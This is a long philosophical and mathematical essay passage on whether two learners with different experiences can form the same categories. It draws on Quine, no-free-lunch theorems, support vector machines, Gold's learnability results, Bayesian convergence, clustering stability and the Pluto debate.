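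Goodman thought we should prefer "green" because people have long used it to make predictions. Olson objects that people who had used "grue" for just as long would have just as good a reason to prefer theirs. On Goodman's view, then, the right way to generalize would depend on a community's past. Olson prefers to say that people can see, without any concept, that green things are alike, whereas grue things need not be alike. Olson therefore infers that human systems of concepts can differ only a little, since they all have to capture what people perceive.

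Titelbaum argues in *Not Enough There There* that distinguishing natural properties from unnatural ones does not solve the problem, because evidence does not contain enough information to favour some conclusions over others. This dispute is about what justifies people in choosing green. But Ruth and Karl will both choose green without any justification, and we need to know why they both do to decide whether they share categories.

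### Quine's spacing of qualities

Quine's explanation is that people are born finding some things more alike than others. In his example, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Natural kind*, a learner rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. "Without some such prior spacing of qualities," Quine writes, "we could never acquire a habit", since everything would be equally alike and equally different, which is the situation Watanabe's theorem describes.

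This is a strong argument that a learner must start with some standard of similarity, since it cannot acquire its first one by noticing which things are similar. But the argument would hold equally well if every child started with a different standard. To explain why people agree, Quine needs a further claim about evolution. In a passage in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he says that the human sense of similarity is presumably a product of natural selection, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature well enough to make simple predictions succeed. In later work he held that natural selection had brought people's standards into harmony in advance, and that this harmony makes communication possible.

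Natural selection gives us reason to expect people's standards to be similar, especially for things that mattered to their ancestors' survival. It gives much less reason to expect two people to draw exactly the same line between dogs and wolf-dog hybrids. Quine also says that a person's sense of similarity changes with age and that science eventually influences it. An adult's bias therefore comes partly from experience, even if a newborn's does not.

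### The no-free-lunch theorems

Mitchell's argument applies to learners without a bias. In the 1990s, David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved results about learners with any bias, now called the no-free-lunch theorems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains them with a bowl of oatmeal that has three yes-or-no features and may or may not be tasty. The eight animals can illustrate the theorems equally well.

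Suppose Ruth decides that "dog" means "barks". She then predicts that animals 3 and 4 are dogs and that 8 is not. If we treat each of the eight categories that fit her data as the correct one in turn, she gets all three animals right in one case, two right in three cases, one right in three cases and none right in one case. On average she gets half of them right. A learner that chose "barks and has spots", or the set of animals 1, 2 and 8, would have the same spread of scores. Wolpert and Schaffer proved that if we average over all possible ways of labelling the items, every learning algorithm mislabels half of the unseen ones.

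Wolpert took this to mean that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. The usual objection is that the average treats every possible world as equally likely, including those where the labels follow no pattern. Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote Rao and colleagues, who wrote in 1995 that this assumption defines "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible". Wolpert replied that people who use a particular algorithm still have to show that the real world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has to justify the uniform average first, and has not done so.

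*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a great deal of structure, and that the biases of neural networks suit it well. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) recommends choosing the simplest theory that fits and says this provably works if the world is structured. It admits that trusting induction because it has worked before is circular. Simplicity also depends on the starting vocabulary. For example, "has spots" is a simple rule with one list of attributes but a complicated rule with another that includes "matched".

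Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker result that does not need the average. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another such algorithm does well, so every such algorithm has a bias. They add that many standard methods do not work from data alone, because the user also supplies a model, which is an explicit choice of bias.

These theorems are about whether a learner gets the right answer, but Ruth and Karl could agree without being right. In Wolpert's patternless world, two learners with the same data and the same bias would agree about every animal, even though both would be wrong half the time.

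### Two learners and two biases

Underdetermination concerns a single body of data, so we cannot infer from it alone whether two learners will differ. Suppose Karl has met animals 3 and 4, which people call dogs, and animals 6, 7 and 8, which they do not. Ruth's dogs all had spots and Karl's were all plain, so the two children have no dog in common. Suppose both children consider only the 28 simple rules. Two of these rules fit Ruth's data, and two fit Karl's. A child might be biased toward the wider of the two rules that fit, or toward the narrower.

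| Bias | Ruth's category | Karl's category |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the wider rule | barks | barks |
| Choose the narrower rule | barks and has spots | barks and is plain |

If Ruth and Karl both choose the wider rule, they form the same category despite their different histories, and they agree about all eight animals. If they both choose the narrower rule, they have the same bias, but their categories have no members in common. Two learners who both have Ruth's data disagree about animals 3 and 4 if one chooses the wider rule and the other the narrower. Neural networks trained on the same data can also come to differ.

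Real people do not always keep to one row of this table. The students in Xu and Tenenbaum's study leaned towards the wider category after seeing one Dalmatian and the narrower one after seeing three.

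## The argument that no two learners share categories, and the gap in it

Ruth and Karl had no dog in common, but when both chose the wider rule they both arrived at the category "barks". Some people would call this an accident of a very small example. Their reasoning goes like this:

1. A learner's categories result from its experience and its way of learning.
2. No two learners have the same experience.
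3. So no two learners have the same categories.

We can grant step 1 even if learners have inborn preferences, because these are part of a learner's way of learning. Step 2 fails for some computer programs, since an engineer can train two of them on the same file. It holds for people, even when they look at the same thing together. Quine describes several people glancing at a square tile. Each stands in a different place, so the tile casts a lopsided four-sided image on each retina, and no two images have the same shape.

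Writers who reason this way seldom reach step 3. Jones, in *Alternate Realities*, an abstract for a conference poster, claims only that two identical learners "can form different categories" if they see different examples, or the same examples in a different order. The psychologist Linda Smith goes a little further in *Emerging Ideas About Categories*. She believes that two people with different histories may well think differently about the same dog, even in the same context. She is arguing against an older view, which she illustrates with a passage from Frank Keil, that everyone uses roughly the same mental representation every time they sort dogs.

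In his draft book *Fundamental Uncertainty*, Gordon Seidoh Worley holds that words get their meaning from each speaker's experience and purposes, so nobody can be totally certain that two people mean exactly the same thing by "cup". He adds that the two meanings only need to be similar enough for people to get on with their lives. One reader of the draft objected that people can learn a word's meaning through experience without the meaning being that experience.

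The version closest to the three steps comes from Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd (2019), in *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings*. They argue that people form concepts from the data they observe, and that because these observations vary wildly, people's concepts are "not likely identical". In one of their examples, toxicologists call anything that could cause harm a "hazard", even water, because a person can drink too much of it. Most other people use the word for things likely to cause harm. Martí and colleagues think this difference led a California judge to rule that coffee drinkers needed a warning.

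*Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, a later paper from the same group (Marti, Wu and colleagues), suggests that differences between people's concepts are "perhaps an inevitable byproduct" of their different experience. But because the people in its experiments fell into clusters, it rejects the view, which it attributes to Casasanto and Lupyan, that every use of a concept is distinct.

These writers mostly discuss concepts, which include more than an extension, so they could be right even if step 3 is false of extensions. Their claims also differ in strength. The experiment with babies and photographs of cats and dogs showed that different experience *can* produce different categories, and one experiment is enough to establish that. One counterexample would refute the claim that it *must*. To judge whether it *probably* does, we need to know something about how learners learn.

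### The missing premise

In the notation used earlier, step 1 says that a learner with history *D* forms the category *f(D)*. Step 2 says that *D* and *D′* differ for any two learners. Even if both learners have the same *f*, it does not follow that *f(D)* and *f(D′)* differ. For that, *f* must never give the same category for two different histories, a property that mathematicians call being one-to-one. The argument therefore needs another premise:

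2a. Different experience always produces different categories.

Pupils who give different answers in an exam can still get the same mark. Without 2a, though, we could argue in the same way that no two pupils got the same mark, because a mark results from the pupil's answers and the examiner's way of marking, and no two pupils wrote exactly the same answers. The many-to-one reply is that different experiences can likewise produce the same categories.

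In Quine's example, people looking at a tile from different positions have different images on their retinas, but all of them call it square. Quine explains that it would be simpler for a child to apply "square" only when the image on its own retina is square, but the teacher is usually standing somewhere else and would correct the child for leaving out tiles it sees at an angle. The child therefore learns a use of the word that works from every position.

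Premise 2a also has an awkward consequence for a single learner. Ruth has seen more by lunchtime than she had by breakfast, so her history is different. If a different history always produces a different category, everything new she sees changes which animals she counts as dogs, and she never uses the same category twice. Smith accepts something similar about thoughts, writing that people do not think exactly the same thing each time they think about a dog, and that what they have seen in the last few minutes matters as well as what they have seen over a lifetime. But Ruth's thoughts about dogs can vary without changing the extension of her word.

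Someone might answer that one squirrel is too small a difference to count. But if we count only large differences, such as which breeds a child has met, plenty of children have had the same experience, which undermines step 2. Step 2 is obviously true only if every minute and every angle counts, and then 2a requires even the most trivial difference to change a category.

### Counting histories and partitions

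If there are only a few items to sort, we can prove that 2a is false for every possible way of learning. Take four animals, a Dalmatian, a basset hound, a wolf and a fox. The number of ways to divide them into groups is as follows:

| Sizes of the groups | Number of partitions |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 |
| 3 and 1 | 4 |
| 2 and 2 | 3 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 6 |
| 1, 1, 1 and 1 | 1 |
| Total | 15 |

Now let a history be an ordered list of ten sightings, each of one of the four animals. There are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 such histories, and a learner's *f* assigns one of the fifteen partitions to each. If no partition came from more than 69,905 histories, the fifteen partitions would account for at most 15 × 69,905 = 1,048,575 histories, one too few. So at least one partition must come from 69,906 or more different histories.

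This is the pigeonhole principle. It applies even to a learner with only two sightings, because there are 4² = 16 such histories and only 15 partitions. We need to assume only that *f* always gives the same partition for the same history.

The count compares learners who have different histories but learn in the same way. Two learners who learn in different ways might never agree, but for reasons unrelated to their different experience. For instance, one might always put all four animals together while the other always keeps them apart.

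The count refutes the claim that different histories must produce different partitions, but we can learn very little from it about whether they probably do. If a learner's *f* spreads the histories over the fifteen partitions as evenly as possible, two such learners with histories picked at random would agree only about one time in fifteen. If instead fourteen of the partitions come from one history each, and the remaining 1,048,562 histories all give the fifteenth, two such learners would almost always agree, and the count is consistent with both cases.

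With more items, the refutation of "must" can fail because histories may no longer outnumber partitions. A hundred items have about 4.8 × 10¹¹⁵ partitions but only 100¹⁰ = 10²⁰ histories of ten sightings, so a learner could in principle have a different partition for every history. Histories outnumber partitions again once the learner has had 58 sightings, since 100⁵⁸ = 10¹¹⁶.

Histories outnumber partitions whenever there are at least two items and at least as many sightings as items. We can describe any partition of *n* items by writing a group number from 1 to *n* beside each item. There are *nⁿ* ways to do this, but fewer partitions, because swapping two group numbers does not change the groups. A history of *n* sightings can take exactly *nⁿ* forms.

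The count is little help with a word like "dog". Ruth's category covers animals she will never meet, so she will never have as many sightings as there are items. In the case that matters most, then, the count neither rules out 2a nor supports it. If 2a were true of a learner, its groupings would have to record its whole history, so that every squirrel it saw, and the order it saw them in, affected which animals it counted as dogs. Nobody has reason to expect a child to learn like that, but the many-to-one reply needs a better basis than a calculation about four animals.

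### What a boundary depends on

A better basis is that learners ignore some of their data. Ten different animals can be seen in 3,628,800 orders, and a learner that ignores order forms the same category from all of them, however many animals the world contains. Jones is right that some learners are sensitive to order, so this holds only for particular ways of learning.

A numerical example shows how much depends on how a learner learns. Suppose Ruth, Karl and Ruth's cousin are learning what their parents mean by "coat weather". Each child remembers a few mornings when a parent said they needed a coat and a few when a parent said they did not. Only the temperature in degrees Celsius matters, and each child must choose a boundary below which a morning is coat weather.

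A child could put the boundary halfway between the warmest morning with a coat and the coldest morning without one, or halfway between the average temperature of the mornings with a coat and the average of those without.

| Child | Coat | No coat | Boundary from splitting the gap | Boundary from comparing averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1, 2, 3 | 7, 8, 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Karl | 0, 3 | 7, 20 | 5 | 7.5 |
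| Cousin | 0, 2, 4 | 7, 8, 9 | 5.5 | 5 |

If Ruth and Karl both split the gap, they agree about every possible morning, although they have only two temperatures in common. Their nearest opposed examples are both 3 and 7, so Karl's memory of a 20-degree morning makes no difference. If they both compare averages, that morning raises Karl's boundary to 7.5, so at 6 degrees he puts on a coat and Ruth does not.

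Karl would also wear a coat at 7 degrees, although his parents had told him he did not need one at that temperature. This mistake does not cause his disagreement with Ruth. If his warmest morning had been 14 degrees instead of 20, his boundary would have been 6, which fits all four of his examples and still differs from Ruth's.

We cannot conclude that learners who compare averages are simply more sensitive to their data. Ruth and her cousin disagree if they both split the gap, because the cousin's warmest coat morning was 4 degrees, but they agree if they both compare averages. They also agree if Ruth splits the gap and her cousin compares averages, even though their histories and ways of learning both differ.

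A child can also remember everything without most of it affecting the boundary. Suppose Ruth and Karl never work out a boundary. Each morning they recall the most similar earlier morning and do what they did then. Below 5 degrees, that earlier morning is always one with a coat, and above 5 degrees it is always one without, so both children behave as if they had put a boundary in the middle of the gap.

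### Support vectors

Computer scientists have built a widely used method, the support vector machine, on the idea of splitting the gap. The method treats each example as a point, with one coordinate for each feature, and finds a boundary that separates two groups of points. Many boundaries may separate them, and the method chooses the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. The boundary is a line when there are two features and a plane when there are three.

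*Support vector machines*, a section of a 2008 textbook, explains that a subset of the examples, usually a small one, determines this boundary. These examples are the support vectors, and the others "play no part" in where the boundary goes. For Ruth and Karl, the support vectors are the mornings of 3 and 7 degrees.

The textbook works through a case with two features and three examples. The closest examples from opposite groups are at (1, 1) and (2, 3). The program draws the boundary at right angles to the line that joins them and halfway along it, which gives

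x₁ + 2x₂ = 5.5

The third example does not affect the boundary. It follows from the textbook's equations that we could add any number of examples without moving the boundary, provided that x₁ + 2x₂ is at most 3 for those in the first group and at least 8 for those in the second. Two programs could each train on a million examples, with only (1, 1) and (2, 3) in common, and draw the same line.

The mathematics makes it clear why. The program calculates the direction of the boundary from a list of numbers **w**, which is a weighted sum of the examples:

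**w** = Σ αᵢ yᵢ **x**ᵢ

Here **x**ᵢ is an example, yᵢ is −1 or +1 depending on the example's group, and αᵢ is the weight the program gives the example. In the textbook's case, both support vectors get a weight of 2/5, so **w** is 2/5 × (2, 3) − 2/5 × (1, 1) = (2/5, 4/5). The third example has a weight of zero, so it drops out of the sum.

*Learning from Examples*, a chapter of another textbook, compares support vector machines with logistic regression, a statistical method that estimates how likely an item is to belong to a group. Both can separate two groups of points with a line. In logistic regression, the exact position of the line depends on all the examples, whereas a support vector machine often needs to keep only a small fraction of them.

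This kind of boundary is very sensitive to a few examples. If Karl's parents had once told him to wear a coat at 4 degrees, that morning would have replaced the one at 3 degrees and moved his boundary to 5.5. With exact temperatures, two children who have each met a random selection of mornings will hardly ever have nearest opposed examples with the same midpoint. So "probably different" is correct for learners that split the gap on a continuous scale, though the difference may be tiny and may not affect how they sort anything. If the thermometer shows only whole degrees, for example, children with boundaries of 5.2 and 5.8 sort every reading the same way. Convergence theorems describe how such differences shrink as learners get more data.

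### Summaries and redundant data

A learner that uses all its examples can still form the same category from different ones. The average of Ruth's coat mornings depends on all three temperatures, since changing any one alone would change it. But 1, 2 and 3 have the same average as 0, 2 and 4. If a learner keeps only *summary statistics*, numbers such as averages that condense a set of data, then histories with the same statistics produce the same category. The boundary from comparing averages depends on even less, because averages of 3 and 7 put it in the same place as averages of 2 and 8.

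Data can also be redundant, meaning that they rule out only what other data have already ruled out. Ruth's five animals in the earlier table left two simple rules, "barks" and "barks and has spots". She would have had the same two rules left if she had met only animals 1, 2 and 6. The two dogs show that ears do not matter. Animal 6 is silent and has spots, so it rules out both "has spots" and the rule that every animal is a dog. Animals 5 and 7 rule out nothing further.

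These examples are redundant only because Ruth considers so few rules. For a learner that considers all 256 categories, each new animal eliminates half of those that still fit, so none is redundant. The bias that lets a learner generalize therefore also lets it reach the same category from different examples.

We can use the same eight animals to see how often this happens. Suppose people call an animal a dog whenever it barks, and two children each meet some of the eight. For three types of learner, the table shows the percentage chance that two children of the same type end up with exactly the same category. The first type counts only the dogs it has met as dogs. The second works out what all the dogs it has met have in common, and counts any animal with those features. The third counts every four-legged animal as a dog, whatever anyone says.

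| What the child counts as a dog | Each child has a 50% chance of meeting each animal | Each child has a 90% chance of meeting each animal |
|---|---|---|
| Only the dogs it has met | 6% | 45% |
| Anything with the features its dogs have in common | 23% | 93% |
| Every four-legged animal | 100% | 100% |

Children in the middle row arrive at "barks" whenever the dogs they have met vary in both coat and ears, which happens for 112 of the 256 sets of animals a child could have met. Martí and colleagues' "not likely identical" would be true of these children if they had a 50% chance of meeting each animal, but false if they had a 90% chance. In both cases, the categories of children who count only the dogs they have met would probably differ, while those of children in the last row never would. Yet all of these children live in the same world and meet its animals with the same chances.

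## Exact agreement and near agreement

When animals differ in only three yes-or-no features, two children can easily arrive at the same one of the 256 possible categories. The first limit of the many-to-one reply comes with continuous scales, where a boundary can fall in infinitely many places. Two learners with different examples will almost never put it in exactly the same place, though they may disagree about very little.

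### Two boundaries on one scale

Suppose Ruth and Karl are learning to tell light grey cards from dark grey ones. Each shade has a number from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and adults call a card light if its number is above 0.5 and dark if it is below. Each child sees *n* cards, with shades picked at random from the whole scale, and hears what adults call them. Each child then puts the boundary halfway between the lightest dark card and the darkest light card, as the gap-splitting children did for "coat weather".

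The chance that the two boundaries coincide exactly is zero. If Ruth's boundary is at 0.503 and Karl's lightest dark card is at 0.49, his darkest light card would have to be at exactly 0.516 for the boundaries to match. There are infinitely many shades, so the chance of picking that particular one is zero.

We can work out how far apart the boundaries are on average as follows, assuming that *n* is fairly large.

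1. Start at 0.5 and move up the scale to the first card. With *n* cards spread over a scale of length 1, this distance averages about 1/*n*. The distance down to the first card below 0.5 has the same average.
2. The child's boundary is off by half the difference between these two distances. To find the average difference, imagine searching in both directions at the same speed. When one search reaches a card, the other still has an average of 1/*n* to go, because an empty stretch behind it does not bring the next card any closer. The difference therefore averages 1/*n*, and the boundary is off by 1/(2*n*) on average. It is as likely to be too high as too low.
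3. Half the time, the two children's boundaries are on opposite sides of 0.5. The children then disagree about every shade between them, which on average covers 1/(2*n*) + 1/(2*n*) = 1/*n* of the scale.
4. The rest of the time, both boundaries are on the same side, and the children disagree only over the difference between their errors. The errors vary in the same way as the distances to the nearest cards, so the searching argument applies again, and this difference averages 1/(2*n*).
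5. The overall average is ½ × 1/*n* + ½ × 1/(2*n*) = 3/(4*n*).

If each child has seen 100 cards, they disagree on about 0.75% of the scale on average. With 1,000 cards each, the figure is 0.075%. After 100 cards each, they have about a 56% chance of sorting the next 100 cards exactly the same way.

### Small errors mean small disagreements

A more general result makes no assumption about how Ruth or Karl learns. If each gives the wrong answer for at most a share *e* of the cases from the same source, they disagree about at most 2*e* of those cases. When their answers differ, at least one of them is wrong, so the share of cases they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates.

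With 100 cards each, Ruth and Karl are each wrong on about 0.5% of the scale on average, so their average disagreement can be at most about 1%. It is only 0.75% because their errors sometimes overlap.

The result holds only if both learners are trying to match the same correct answers and we measure both error rates on the same source. Each case also counts in proportion to how often it turns up. If one animal in a thousand is a wolf-dog hybrid, Ruth and Karl could disagree about every hybrid and still disagree about only 0.1% of animals.

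### Learners that settle on exactly the right category

Some learners can reach exact agreement if the possible categories form a suitable list. E. Mark Gold proved the main results in 1967, in work on how children could learn a language. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, explains that Gold treated a language as a set of sentences. The learner receives an endless sequence of sentences from one language and guesses the language after each one. If all its guesses are correct from some point on, it has identified the language "in the limit". A learner can learn a class of languages if it does this for every language in the class, on every such sequence that includes each of the language's sentences at least once.

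The items don't have to be sentences. Suppose a child knows that a word means either "Dalmatians" or "dogs" and hears it used only for animals it applies to. The child can guess "Dalmatians" until someone uses the word for another kind of dog, and then switch to "dogs" for good. If the word means "dogs", Karl might switch on his first day and Ruth after three years, but they end up with exactly the same category.

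If the word means "Dalmatians", however, the child is right from the start but can never be sure, because the next example might be a terrier. Vitányi and Chater (2013), in *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities*, compare this to being told to turn right at the last intersection without knowing which intersection is last. Johnson shows that a learner who must succeed within a fixed number of examples can fail whenever two candidate categories overlap, because all of those examples might belong to both.

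For some lists of categories, no learner can identify every category on the list. Suppose items are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and the candidates are "item 1", "items 1 and 2", "items 1 to 3" and so on, together with "all the items". A teacher can show item 1 repeatedly until the learner guesses "item 1", then add item 2 until the learner guesses "items 1 and 2", and continue in the same way. If the learner makes the matching guess at every stage, it eventually sees every item but never settles on "all the items". If at some stage it never makes that guess, the teacher adds no more items, and the learner fails to identify the category it is being shown.

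Corrections solve this particular problem. A learner that also hears which items are *not* in the category can guess "all the items" until it hears of an exception, and will eventually find the last item that belongs. Ruth's father gave her such a correction when he told her the pony was not a dog. In *Iterated limiting recursion*, Schubert (1974) applies Gold's results to machines that learn from labelled patterns. If a program can list a class of computable rules, a machine can identify any rule in that class in the limit, but no machine can do this for the class of all computable rules.

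Gold's results support the many-to-one reply less than they first seem to. His learners can meet items in different orders and with different repetitions, but each eventually meets every item in the category, whereas Ruth and Karl will never meet every dog.

The results also depend on the candidates being separate. Vitányi and Chater note that a learner generally cannot settle on the exact value of a continuous quantity. With a suitable list of candidates, each wrong one differs from the truth by some definite amount, and a learner with enough data can detect the difference. On a continuous scale, some wrong candidates are always too close to the truth for the data to rule out. If Ruth and Karl knew that adults put boundaries only at exact tenths, they could round their own boundaries to the nearest tenth. After 100 cards each, fewer than one such pair of children in 10,000 would disagree.

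### Different samples and different starting points

A Bayesian learner spreads its confidence over many candidates and shifts it as data come in. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that, under fairly general conditions, this confidence eventually concentrates as closely as we like around the truth. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (Miller, 2018) states the conditions, which are that the examples must be independent draws from one source and any two candidates must predict different data. If Ruth and Karl draw separate samples from the same source, the theorem lets us expect both to end up close to the truth, and so to each other.

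The requirement that different candidates predict different data is easy to break. On a street where every dog is a Dalmatian, "dogs" and "Dalmatians" predict exactly the same labels.

Doob's theorem is also limited, as Miller acknowledges, because it guarantees success only for a set of possible truths to which the learner gave a total probability of 1 at the start. A learner that begins certain of one wrong candidate satisfies the theorem and never finds the truth. Miller replies that for many models a sensible choice of starting probabilities makes the exceptions negligible. But the theorem does not identify the exceptions, and there can be a great many when the candidates vary in infinitely many dimensions.

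David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a different result in 1962, which people can easily confuse with Doob's. It concerns two learners who start with different probabilities but see *the same* data. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the theorem, gives the example of two people watching one coin. One of them initially expects heads about 11% of the time and the other about 89%, while the true figure is 65%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point. (Strictly speaking, a related theorem covers a coin with a fixed bias like this one.)

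By the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, if one person rules out nothing the other thinks possible, the other can be certain that their forecasts will converge. For both to be certain, neither can rule out anything the other thinks possible. If one is certain that a coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other is certain that it lands heads 70% of the time, no number of flips will make their forecasts converge. The theorem assumes that both people have the same evidence, so it is about differences in inductive bias and gives no reason to expect Ruth and Karl to agree after meeting different dogs.

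### Sorting without labels

Learners sometimes have to sort items without being given labels. A common method is k-means, which finds a chosen number of centres and groups each item with its nearest centre. It tries to minimise the average squared distance from the items to their centres.

Suppose Ruth and Karl each collect pebbles from the same beach, where half the pebbles weigh between 0 and 4 grams and half between 12 and 16 grams, with the weights spread evenly within each range. If they use k-means to sort their pebbles into two groups, they will agree. For three groups, they have to split either the light pebbles or the heavy ones. Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál point out in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* that the two solutions are equally good, with centres at 1, 3 and 14 or at 2, 13 and 15. Which solution each person gets depends on the pebbles they happened to collect, so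 even with enormous collections Ruth and Karl get different solutions half the time.

If slightly more than half of the pebbles are heavy, splitting the heavy ones becomes the better solution, and two large enough collections will almost always lead to it. Ben-David and colleagues prove a general version of this for methods whose scores get arbitrarily close to the best possible as samples grow. Disagreement between learners shrinks towards zero if the source has a single best grouping, but some remains, however much data they have, if the source has several best groupings that are mirror images of one another. The proof of agreement uses the same doubling as the 2*e* result, because two groupings that are each close to the best one must be close to each other.

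Agreement of this kind does not require natural groups. If the weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1 with no gaps, k-means still has one best solution for any number of groups, which is to cut the range into equal pieces. Two learners with large samples will therefore agree on where to cut.

Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, explains that when there is one best solution, the disagreement typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*. A hundred times as much data therefore reduces it only tenfold, whereas the disagreement over grey cards would fall a hundredfold. The disputed items lie near the boundaries between groups. Image-recognition programs trained on different pictures also tend to diverge in fine detail. In practice, k-means can stop at a solution that is not the best, so two learners may differ because they started with different centres. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008)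 add that without strong assumptions about the source, nobody can guarantee how closely the stability seen in samples of a given size matches its long-run value.

### Different sources and new cases

Nearly all these results assume that both learners learn from the same source. Suppose instead that Karl sees only cards darker than 0.4 or lighter than 0.9. However many he sees, his boundary settles near 0.65, and he never misclassifies the kind of card he learned from. Ruth still sees the whole range and puts her boundary near 0.5. They disagree about nearly every shade between 0.5 and 0.65, or 15% of the scale, and more cards from the same two sources will not change this. The 2*e* result does not guarantee near-zero disagreement here, because Karl's error rate on Ruth's cards is about 15%.

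Learners who share a source can still disagree about a case unlike any they have met. In 1990 astronomers agreed that the solar system had nine planets, but two astronomers could have been following different rules. One might have counted anything orbiting the Sun that was at least as massive as Pluto, and the other anything orbiting the Sun that was far more massive than everything else near its orbit. As far as anyone knew, both rules picked out the same nine bodies.

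Astronomers then began to find many icy bodies beyond Neptune. One of them, Eris, discovered in 2005, has more mass than Pluto (Pearson, 2026, *Making Pluto a planet again sounds simple. It isn't*). The first astronomer would have to accept Eris as a tenth planet. The second would have to reject Eris and, since Pluto turned out to have so many neighbours, drop Pluto too. These discoveries would therefore make the two astronomers disagree about Pluto, which both had counted as a planet.

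On 24 August 2006, the International Astronomical Union, which oversees the naming of bodies in space, voted on how it would use the word "planet". Under its definition, a planet orbits the Sun, has enough gravity to be nearly round, and has "cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit" (IAU 2006). This left eight planets and made Pluto a dwarf planet. Astronomers could have learned more about Pluto and Eris from further observations, but they would still have had to choose which rule to use.

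People still disagreed after the vote. In 2026 the head of NASA, Jared Isaacman, told a congressional hearing that he wanted Pluto reinstated. Pearson notes that a definition broad enough to include Pluto could add more than 100 other planets, perhaps including the Moon. The 2006 definition also does not cover every new case. National Geographic's *Pluto Got Demoted 20 Years Ago* (2026) describes a gaseous world almost as large as Jupiter that orbits a brown dwarf, which itself orbits a star. A brown dwarf is heavier than a planet but too light to be a star. Astronomers did not know whether to call the gaseous world a planet or a moon, and the definition does not settle the question because it covers only bodies that orbit the Sun.

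### How much sameness sharing requires

On a strict view, two people share a category only if they would agree about every possible case. The argument for inevitable difference then succeeds for Ruth, Karl and the grey cards, because their boundaries have no chance of matching exactly. The strict view also fits the ordinary meaning of "same". If near agreement were enough, Ruth could share a category with Karl, and Karl could share one with Ruth's cousin, even though Ruth and her cousin differed too much to share one.

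Without a common standard, small differences between neighbors in a chain of people could add up to a large difference between people far apart in it. This problem is smaller if everyone learns from the same corrections. If a thousand people in a chain judge the same cases, and each is wrong about at most 1% of them, no two people disagree about more than 2%, however far apart they are.

The strict view also has a drawback. Ruth's boundary moves whenever she sees a card that falls between her lightest dark card and her darkest light one. After her first 100 cards, there is about a 75% chance that the next 100 will move it at least once. If it moves, the strict view implies that she no longer shares a category with her earlier self, even though she would sort almost every card as before.

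Others hold that sharing a category means only near agreement. Seidoh Worley takes roughly this position about "cup", and Johnson's account of ordinary language learning allows it. Johnson contrasts Gold's exact standard with the one psychologists use, by which a child has learned a language after acquiring it or something sufficiently similar. If sharing a category required more than near agreement, hardly anyone would share a word for anything that varies continuously, yet people can ask each other for "the light grey one" and be understood.

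But "near agreement" has no definite meaning until we decide which cases to count and how much disagreement to allow. Two astronomers might disagree only about whether Pluto is a planet. That is one case in nine if we count the traditional planets, but fewer than one in a million if we count all known bodies orbiting the Sun. The larger count makes their disagreement look trivial, even though Pluto is the case they care about.

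Near agreement is therefore a reasonable standard for everyday communication, where most cases are far from any boundary. But it is a poor guide to what a particular disagreement is about, because people do not disagree about a random selection of cases. After 100 cards each, Ruth and Karl agree about more than 99% of shades on average. If they both see a card accurately and still disagree about whether it is light, its shade must lie between their boundaries, and looking at it again will not resolve the disagreement.

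## Same grouping, different concept

Even if Ruth's and Karl's boundaries match exactly, so that they agree about every shade of grey and every animal, they may still think of the category in different ways. This is the second limit of the many-to-one reply, which is only about how learners group things.

### Hearts, kidneys and triangles

In a well-known example of Quine's, every creature with a heart also has kidneys, and vice versa. If Ruth sorts creatures by whether they have hearts and Karl sorts them by whether they have kidneys, the two children will sort every existing creature the same way. But we can easily imagine a creature with a heart and no kidneys, perhaps one that gets rid of its waste through its skin. Ruth would put it with the creatures that have hearts, while Karl would put it with those that have no kidneys.

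A closed figure with straight sides has as many corners as sides, so if Ruth identifies triangles by counting corners and Karl by counting sides, they agree about every possible figure, but they are still doing different things. If someone tears one corner off a drawing of a triangle, Ruth can count only the two remaining corners, while Karl can still see parts of all three sides.

Words that apply to nothing raise the same problem. There are no unicorns or griffins, so "unicorn" and "griffin" have the same empty extension, but most people would say the words differ in meaning. *Minds without Meanings*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, discusses a book by Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Their theory of concepts has no place for intensions, so they try to undermine the intuition that such words differ in meaning.

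### Four standards for sharing a concept

Whether Ruth and Karl share a concept depends on what they must have in common. Here are four possible standards.

| Standard | What must match | Does the many-to-one reply meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same extension | Which things belong | Yes, whenever two histories lead to the same category |
| Same intension | The features or conditions each person goes by | Sometimes |
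| Same typicality ordering | Which members are better examples than others | Sometimes |
| Same links to other concepts | What each person believes, remembers and infers about the members | Almost never |

The children who were learning about "coat weather" illustrate the first three. When Ruth and Karl split the gap, both put the boundary at 5 degrees. If both follow the rule "below 5 degrees", they have the same intension and extension. If Ruth follows the rule but Karl does whatever he did on the most similar morning he remembers, they have only the same extension.

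People also find some members of a category more typical than others. Most find a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Suppose each child finds a morning more typical of coat weather the closer its temperature is to the average of the coat mornings the child remembers. Ruth's average is 2 degrees, so she finds a morning of 2.5 degrees more typical than one of 1 degree. Karl's average is 1.5 degrees, so he finds the colder morning more typical. Although they agree about which mornings need a coat, they disagree about which are the best examples.

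Two people can also order mornings the same way but group them differently. The coat mornings that Ruth's cousin remembers also average 2 degrees, so the cousin orders the mornings exactly as Ruth does. But the cousin's boundary was 5.5 degrees, so they disagree about a morning of 5.2 degrees.

Links to other concepts are the hardest to match. Karl connects dogs with being knocked over, and Ruth connects them with the smell of a blanket. If all these connections are part of the concept, the argument for inevitable difference is nearly right, since two people with different lives will hardly ever have all the same beliefs and memories. But then Ruth would not even share the concept with her earlier self.

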